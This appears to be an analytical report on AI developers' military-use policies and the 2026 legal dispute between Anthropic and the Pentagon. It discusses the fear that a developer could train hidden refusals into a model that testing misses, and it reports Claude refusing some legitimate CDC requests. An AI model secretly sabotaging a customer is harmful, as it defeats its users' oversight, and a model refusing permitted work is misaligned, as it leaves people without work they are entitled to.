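The uncertainty about DARPA may have been genuine, but OpenAI could have resolved it by adding a sentence that permitted defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it deleted the whole category. The deletion fits better with the explanation Palazzolo gave at the time in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that a narrower restriction could let OpenAI into the lucrative defence market. Microsoft, a close partner that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was already a major defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software.

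OpenAI's old ban may have had little practical effect by then. The company had declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

OpenAI's defence work grew over the next two years. *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI* (Heath, 2024) noted in October 2024 that OpenAI counted DARPA and the Los Alamos National Laboratory among the users of its models. On 4 November OpenAI announced a first, limited agreement to supply ChatGPT Enterprise to the Defense Department for unclassified work, according to *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (DefenseScoop, 2024). In December OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The contract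 for classified networks came in 2026.

OpenAI's explanations in January 2024 did not mention China or any other rival state. Joe Biden was still president, so a new administration can't explain the change. Meta and Anthropic still forbade military use, so OpenAI was not catching up with them. Access to a new customer is the simplest explanation. Rivalry between states may still have mattered indirectly, because it is one reason the Pentagon wanted these tools.

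### Meta and the Chinese army's use of Llama

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download a model, train it further and run it without Meta's help. The licence terms forbade military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce them.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had ignored Meta's ban on military use (Pomfret and Pang 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). The researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

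Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the American military. It looks like a reaction, but a longer chronology suggests otherwise:

- **27 March 2024.** Meta told the US Commerce Department that if the United States restricted the sharing of AI models, foreign technology might "become the global norm". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying that others would fill the vacuum.
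- **June 2024.** The ChatBIT paper appeared in China.
- **30 October 2024.** Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government", according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024).
- **1 November 2024.** Reuters reported on ChatBIT.
- **4 November 2024.** Clegg announced that national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and named 14 partner companies.

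Meta's partners had started working with Llama before November. On the day of Clegg's announcement, Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, showed DefenseScoop a model called Defense Llama that it had tuned from Llama 3 "over the last year". Meta had released Llama 3 only in April, so the tuning probably took less than a year. Some military commands were already using the model on classified networks. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced the same day that it had built Llama into an internal tool for processing large amounts of data. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also thought it unlikely that Meta could have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days.

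Meta had therefore almost certainly decided to allow some American military use before Reuters published its report, though the date of the decision isn't public. The report may have affected when and how Meta announced the decision, since Reuters had asked the company for comment before publishing. Five days before the announcement, when Heath asked about military uses, a Meta spokesperson named only civilian projects, such as access to safe water and help with student aid forms.

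Meta kept its ban on military use. A New York Times report in the Deccan Herald described its decision to let American agencies use Llama as an exception to the acceptable use policy, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, found that the policy for Llama 3 still prohibited military applications in July 2025. Permission now depends on who the user is, so an American agency may use Llama to analyse intelligence, while the same work by the Chinese army remains "unauthorized", in the words of a Meta official.

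Scale AI also had to reduce Llama's trained refusals. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, told DefenseScoop that officers asking about war planning had received answers such as "You should seek a diplomatic solution". His team trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy so that it would refuse less often. Because the weights are public, a contractor could do this itself, and the Chinese researchers could adapt their copy too. The written ban mainly constrained companies that Meta could sue or refuse to work with, most of them American or allied.

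### What Meta gained by citing China

Rivalry with China was one of the main reasons Meta gave for allowing military use. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, argued that one family of open models would become the world's standard, as Android had for phones. China was investing heavily to make that standard Chinese, and he thought American military use would help establish an American one.

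Meta also had a domestic reason to make this argument. After the Reuters report, Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for a bill, the ENFORCE Act, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". According to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, the bill could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing model weights at all. A company whose models already served the US military was in a better position to oppose such a bill. Meyer thought Clegg was defending Meta's idea of open-source AI at least as much as offering help to the armed forces.

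Fear of China therefore led some members of Congress to want tighter limits on releasing models, but it gave Meta a reason to loosen its limits on how its models could be used.

Direct revenue is a weaker explanation, since Meta gave the models away and said there was "no payment involved" in its civilian partnerships. Meta did have a commercial interest in wide adoption, which Zuckerberg told investors would lead to improvements in Llama that Meta could use in its own products. Domestic politics may also have played a part. Donald Trump had recently threatened to jail Zuckerberg, and Clegg published his post the day before the presidential election. But Meta had recruited its partners before the result was known.

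Without a Chinese rival, contractors would still have wanted a free and adaptable model, and Meta would probably have let them use its model eventually. But Meta would have had less need to defend open models in Washington, and so less reason to publicize the decision. State rivalry explains more of Meta's decision than of OpenAI's, although it influenced Meta indirectly, through the company's fear of American regulation.

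### Google removes its list in February 2025

Google revised its principles on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change. The new principles have three headings, "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". They do not list applications that Google will not pursue.

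Google kept part of the old list in softer form. It still says its work will stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. But it dropped the two bans on specific uses, weapons and surveillance. International law doesn't replace the weapons ban, because it permits many weapons and regulates how armies use them. The Verge observed that the text under the heading on responsible development contained no specific commitments.

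Hassabis and Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. They said democracies should lead, and companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not name China. They also gave reasons unrelated to rivalry: AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and the G7 and other bodies had since published common standards. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not mention the promises Google was withdrawing.

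In the same post, Google announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, which now covered the risk that an AI system would deliberately undermine human control and included new recommendations on protecting models from theft. Google had removed the promises that limited what it could sell to governments. If it had been lowering its safeguards in general to keep up with China, we might expect it to have weakened the framework as well.

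The timing points to domestic politics. Google made the revision two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration and twelve days after Trump signed his order on AI "dominance". Google said it had planned the update for a long time, according to a summary of WIRED's *Google lifts a ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance*. Outsiders cannot easily check this. If it is true, the new administration may have affected the date or the wording more than the decision.

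Google's competitors had also loosened their restrictions before it did. The Decoder described Google as joining other large AI developers that already worked with defence contractors. OpenAI had narrowed its ban a year earlier, Anthropic had begun to accommodate intelligence work in July 2024, and Meta had opened Llama to military use that November. By 2025 Google's weapons ban could lose it contracts without denying the Pentagon much, as had happened with Maven. Competition between companies seems the best of the three explanations, although it does not explain why the Pentagon's demand had grown.

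Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have made defence work more acceptable to the public and to engineers, but the dates fit poorly with the idea that it caused the changes. OpenAI kept its ban for nearly two years after the invasion and Google for nearly three. Meta released its first Llama model, and then set terms banning military use, only in 2023. A change in attitudes could have made a ban easier to drop without determining when a company dropped it.

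### The case for arming democracies

Defenders of these changes argue that authoritarian states will use AI militarily whatever American companies promise, so a refusal mainly deprives democracies of it. Researchers linked to the Chinese army used Llama for ChatBIT despite the ban, which supports the first half of this argument. Tadross made a similar point about the Pentagon, telling DefenseScoop that not adopting such tools was riskier than adopting them "in a measured and responsible way".

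ChatBIT is weaker evidence that the Chinese army had gained an advantage. Its developers used an outdated model and only 100,000 military dialogue records, a number that Joelle Pineau, a Meta research executive, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not confirm the tool's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta called the alleged role of one old model "irrelevant" to the wider competition.

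Better tools might also make war less harmful to civilians. In his demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building. It listed factors to consider, such as the distance between the two, while another commercial model declined to answer. A sensible list doesn't show that the model would choose the right weapon. Khlaaf warned that language models are biased and often wrong, and that using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. Her objection applies equally to the armies of democracies.

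Human rights groups were more concerned with surveillance. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), said that Google had set a "dangerous precedent" and pointed to the use of AI for mass surveillance and discrimination. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) objected that vague language had replaced definite promises. Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to Pichai that raised similar concerns.

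Google's staff were also alarmed, according to Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons*. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the 2018 principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", VentureBeat reported. Employees had persuaded Google to give up a contract and adopt a ban in 2018, but in 2025 the company did not reverse its decision to drop the ban.

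The argument for democratic leadership in AI is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. An army that faces a well-armed opponent has an obvious use for better weapons, but it is harder to see why it would need surveillance that violates international norms, the only kind Google's old rule excluded. A democracy can also turn surveillance tools on its own citizens, which does little to protect it from a foreign army. And despite Google's stated belief in democratic leadership, its new principles don't rule out sales to undemocratic governments.

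## Anthropic and the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to drop two restrictions, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Two lawsuits have since put the government's demand, its reasons and its threats on the public record. When Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened their bans on military work, outsiders could only guess whether officials had pressured them.

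### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The office wanted AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for work ranging from combat to office administration. Its chief, Doug Matty, said that AI helped the department "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries", without naming any.

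The terms stayed mostly secret until September 2026, when a freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to refine their models with the military in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

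The Pentagon and the companies were to exchange information. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. The companies would comment on those plans, describe how their newest models performed and take part in simulated crises. They would also forecast the risks of their next models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise".

In July 2025, the Pentagon was paying developers to tell it where their models might fail. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Her objection would apply equally to a developer that decides for itself when its model is safe enough for a weapon. But a developer can warn a customer about a use without claiming a right to forbid it, and Anthropic's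 later dispute with the Pentagon was over that right.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thought the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on military use of their AI. Both companies had agreed to help build "autonomous systems" while claiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rule, because an autonomous system might just schedule repairs or sort supplies. But the published wording doesn't make clear where the permitted work stopped.

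### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out his AI strategy in a memorandum published by the Department of War (2026). He began by quoting the aim of "dominance" from Trump's executive order of January 2025, and called the military's adoption of AI a race that would last for the foreseeable future.

Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as people intend. He explicitly traded safety for speed, as players do in the formal models of a race, but he did not estimate either risk.

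Hegseth ordered that the military receive new models within 30 days of their public release, and that officials treat this as a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, certification and permission to connect new software among the possible "blockers", and wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

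Later in the memorandum, in a paragraph on responsible AI, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services by 8 July 2026. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The clause leaves the Pentagon's own policies in place, but the board can waive them, so a limit on autonomous weapons would be secure only if Congress had written it into law.

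Hegseth justified the demand for unrestricted models on military grounds and with a domestic complaint about the politics of AI companies. Most of the memorandum is about speed and military advantage, but the paragraph containing the clause starts with diversity programmes and "social ideology", which he said had no place in the department. He also wanted to exclude models whose "ideological 'tuning'" got in the way of truthful answers.

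Hegseth named no foreign country. He wrote only of "adversaries" and "the enemy", though his readers would have thought of China, and the classified annexes he mentioned may be more specific. He used the phrase "AI arms race" once, to argue for systems whose parts the military could replace quickly. Such systems would also make it easier to replace a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms. The public text supports the claim that he believed in a race, but in it he didn't connect the clause to anything a particular rival had done.

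### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

The Pentagon made the same demand of Anthropic about four months before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance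 after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 contract.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lin writes that the demand came during talks about GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The Intercept reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over classified networks. Both accounts may describe the same talks, since Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to work at every classification level.

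Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions before anyone had threatened it, but it refused to give up the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged draft contract language, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin describes their messages as respectful.

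The two sides were less polite in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

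Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needs it.

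Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. In the same week, however, Anthropic loosened a different kind of promise by narrowing its pause commitment.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social, his social media site, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified networks the same day.

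Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### The Pentagon's case: law, elections and reliable weapons

The administration's main argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the armed forces may act, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War. If every supplier could add its own limits, what a unit was allowed to do would depend on whose software it had.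 A future supplier might also add limits that people who admire Anthropic's would find appalling.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. On this account, Anthropic's two restrictions would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do, and its objection was to letting a company set them.

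Commanders also need to know in advance whether a weapon will work. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't settle whether, for example, Claude may help run a defence system that has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to a red line. There would be no time for such a call during a missile attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier means no harm.

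This worry grew when an Anthropic executive questioned another supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

Michael made a much stronger claim in the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can do neither, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't access it, alter it or see what users ask it. Changing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before installing.

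In court, the government narrowed its concern to future models. It argued that Anthropic might train a hidden refusal into the next version, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss it because nobody can fully inspect what a large AI model has learned. Lin replied that any AI supplier could do this. But Anthropic had turned down a deal rather than allow two particular uses, so an official could reasonably worry that its next model would refuse them. That worry is a sensible reason to test Anthropic's models more thoroughly or buy from someone else, but it doesn't show that a company that openly stated its limits would secretly sabotage a customer.

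### Anthropic's case: unreliable models and outdated law

Anthropic's argument about weapons is technical. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers didn't intend, and the danger grows when they act without supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic based its limits on knowledge of how the models fail, not on doubts about military judgement. On this view, the ban resembles a crane manufacturer's load limit, which is based on when the crane is likely to fall over, even if no law forbids a heavier load. The case for the ban would weaken as models became more reliable.

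A general could reply that armies often use imperfect equipment and that the military, once warned, should decide whether to take the risk. That reply is weakened by Hegseth having just told his department to worry more about delay than about misaligned models. The civilians and soldiers whom an unreliable weapon might kill also have no say in the contract.

Anthropic also argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

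An agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's travel, spending and contacts. Combining them into a detailed picture of one person's life used to take an analyst many hours, which limited how many people the agency could watch. A model could do this for millions of people. Every step might be lawful, although no legislature decided to allow the result. A promise to obey the law then gives less protection than it did when the law was written. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

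This second argument depends less on technical expertise. Anthropic's engineers know more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but they have no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic can answer that it didn't try to decide this for the country. It declined to supply one product for one purpose, and offered to help the Pentagon find another supplier.

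The red lines also protected people less than the publicity suggested. Lin found they were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran in March 2026, including for "target identification". This happened during the six-month phase-out and might not have crossed either line, provided people decided whom to attack. Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

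The Pentagon therefore refused to sign a promise that Anthropic had no way of checking. Parnell said the department didn't want the forbidden uses, in which case it gave up a model it valued over a principle. But it may have wanted to keep those uses open, and the record doesn't show which explanation is true.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and on 9 March the company challenged each in a different court. Lin, in California, heard the case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Lin also heard the challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162) about 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

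| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be the source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
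| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to reply were enough |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government |

Congress passed the first law in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would plant faulty or malicious components in military systems. Two years later the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin concluded that the law covers secret attacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the required step of explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss any.

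The 2018 law is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" doesn't have to imply a bad motive, which makes the supplier's reasons irrelevant. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

A contract clause that bans surveillance doesn't alter the model as a trained refusal does, so it would be odd to say that the clause manipulates the product. But Katsas argued that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would "fail to engage". He also noted that Claude had already refused some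 tasks for government users.

Lin had looked at one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency had suspected malice. She also stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

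The two findings are compatible. Anthropic can't enforce its contract through the current model, but it could try to do so through the next one. The judges disagreed about whether that possibility was serious enough to justify the designation.

Katsas's reading could apply to every frontier developer, because each one trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its products in his sense. The law still requires the government to find a risk to national security, but a developer can no longer avoid a designation merely by showing that it acted openly and in good faith.

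The laws' different wording doesn't fully explain why the courts disagreed. They also reached opposite conclusions on free speech and fair procedure, which are constitutional questions that arise whichever law Hegseth used.

On free speech, Lin relied heavily on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, who had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance". She thought the government wouldn't have gone so far over the contract alone, because it had accepted the same restrictions for two years and kept negotiating after the designation. The measures also reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a response to the company's refusal to sign a contract.

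On procedure, Lin thought a short conversation could have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works. According to Anthropic's petition, the appeals court decided that hearing from the company beforehand wouldn't have changed the outcome.

In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin also accepted that courts should defer to the government on security, but thought she still had to check its evidence.

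Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her warning seems right about the incentives the ruling creates. Before the ruling, a developer that refused a term expected to lose a sale. Now it also risks being excluded from its other customers' defence work. According to the petition for review that Anthropic (2026) filed in March, the exclusion covers the company's present and future products and extends to subcontracts.

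For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban. On 13 October the company asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, either before the same panel or before all its judges. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by then.

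### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year), which was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

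The ban on commercial dealings threatened much more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of working with the company. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

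Anthropic could have lost suppliers as well as customers. Google has a Pentagon contract, and Particle News reports that it also provides Anthropic with computing capacity. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Google to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed such a ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Some law firms had advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

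Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for help, so it had reason to make the harm look large. The forecasts also assume that the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended the ones challenged in her court on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's post. The appeals court was less impressed by the likely losses, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm".

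Anthropic continued to grow quickly. Particle News put the company's annualised revenue at $47 billion by the time it submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, more than three times the February figure. A funding round had valued Anthropic at about $965 billion. Later, Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported that the share listing might value it at $2 trillion.

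Anthropic says in the prospectus for that listing that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. It also warns investors of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation. Companies list every plausible danger in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus lists the Pentagon as a risk alongside the possibility that AI will destroy humanity.

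The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation hadn't hurt Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction. Demand for AI was also rising fast, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. The figures do show that a developer with a large commercial business could refuse the Pentagon and survive, at least while a court blocked the harshest measures. A smaller company that sold mainly to the armed forces would have had much more trouble doing the same.

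In a brief to Lin's court, trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared the government would treat them similarly without warning. Lin thought the government had meant to make a public example of Anthropic. If she was right, the effect on other developers' promises may matter more than Anthropic's own losses.

### Foreign rivals, or who decides

Fear of foreign rivals helps explain why the Pentagon was so eager for frontier models. Hegseth's memorandum repeatedly uses the language of a race, and he explicitly preferred speed to better alignment. Iran mattered too, since the United States was fighting it when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. But Iran was not a leading developer of AI, so the war is weak evidence for an AI arms race.

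When they punished Anthropic in posts on 27 February, Trump objected to a company dictating how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power". Neither named a foreign country. The appeals court judges also traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). When the government won in September, Michael celebrated that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

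As with Google's old bans, state rivalry explains the Pentagon's demand over weapons better than its demand over surveillance. A drone that chooses its own targets could keep fighting after an enemy jams the radio link to its operator. Mass surveillance of Americans might uncover some foreign spies, but it would do little else against another state.

Rivalry between states also does not explain well what the government did next. Anthropic had offered Claude for all but two of the uses the Pentagon wanted. A department worried mainly about falling behind could have accepted and bought other companies' models for those two. Instead, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, which Hegseth had just called exquisite. Two months earlier, he had told them to get the best models as fast as possible.

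Hegseth himself had said that the other suppliers raised no such concerns. On his account, then, the Pentagon had little need to give up one supplier to deter the others from setting conditions, though such deterrence might help in a long race. The other suppliers' willingness also made his threat credible because he could replace Claude, so commercial rivalry gave the Pentagon that power even though it didn't give it the motive.

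In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it, while government lawyers were still defending the claim that Anthropic threatened national security. Officials returned to the company because they urgently wanted the new capability, even though Anthropic had not changed its two red lines.

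Without a foreign rival, the Pentagon would probably have adopted AI more slowly and had less reason to insist on autonomous weapons. But an administration that regarded Anthropic as "woke" and resented its terms could easily have quarreled with it over surveillance anyway. The dispute over who decides how the military may use AI, made worse by domestic politics, explains Anthropic's punishment better than rivalry with China does.

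## The contracts that OpenAI, Google and others signed

On 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. OpenAI says it kept the same red lines as Anthropic and found better ways to protect them. If so, it hardly undercut Anthropic, but much of the contract text needed to check this is secret.

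### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published three red lines and extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The extracts begin with broad permission for the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational needs and established safety protocols. The restrictions that follow are narrower than the red lines.

| Red line as announced | What the extract of 28 February rules out |
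|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, within limits set by existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | "Independently" directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval |

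The extract also forbids domestic police work, except where the law allows it. One of the laws it names is the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police.

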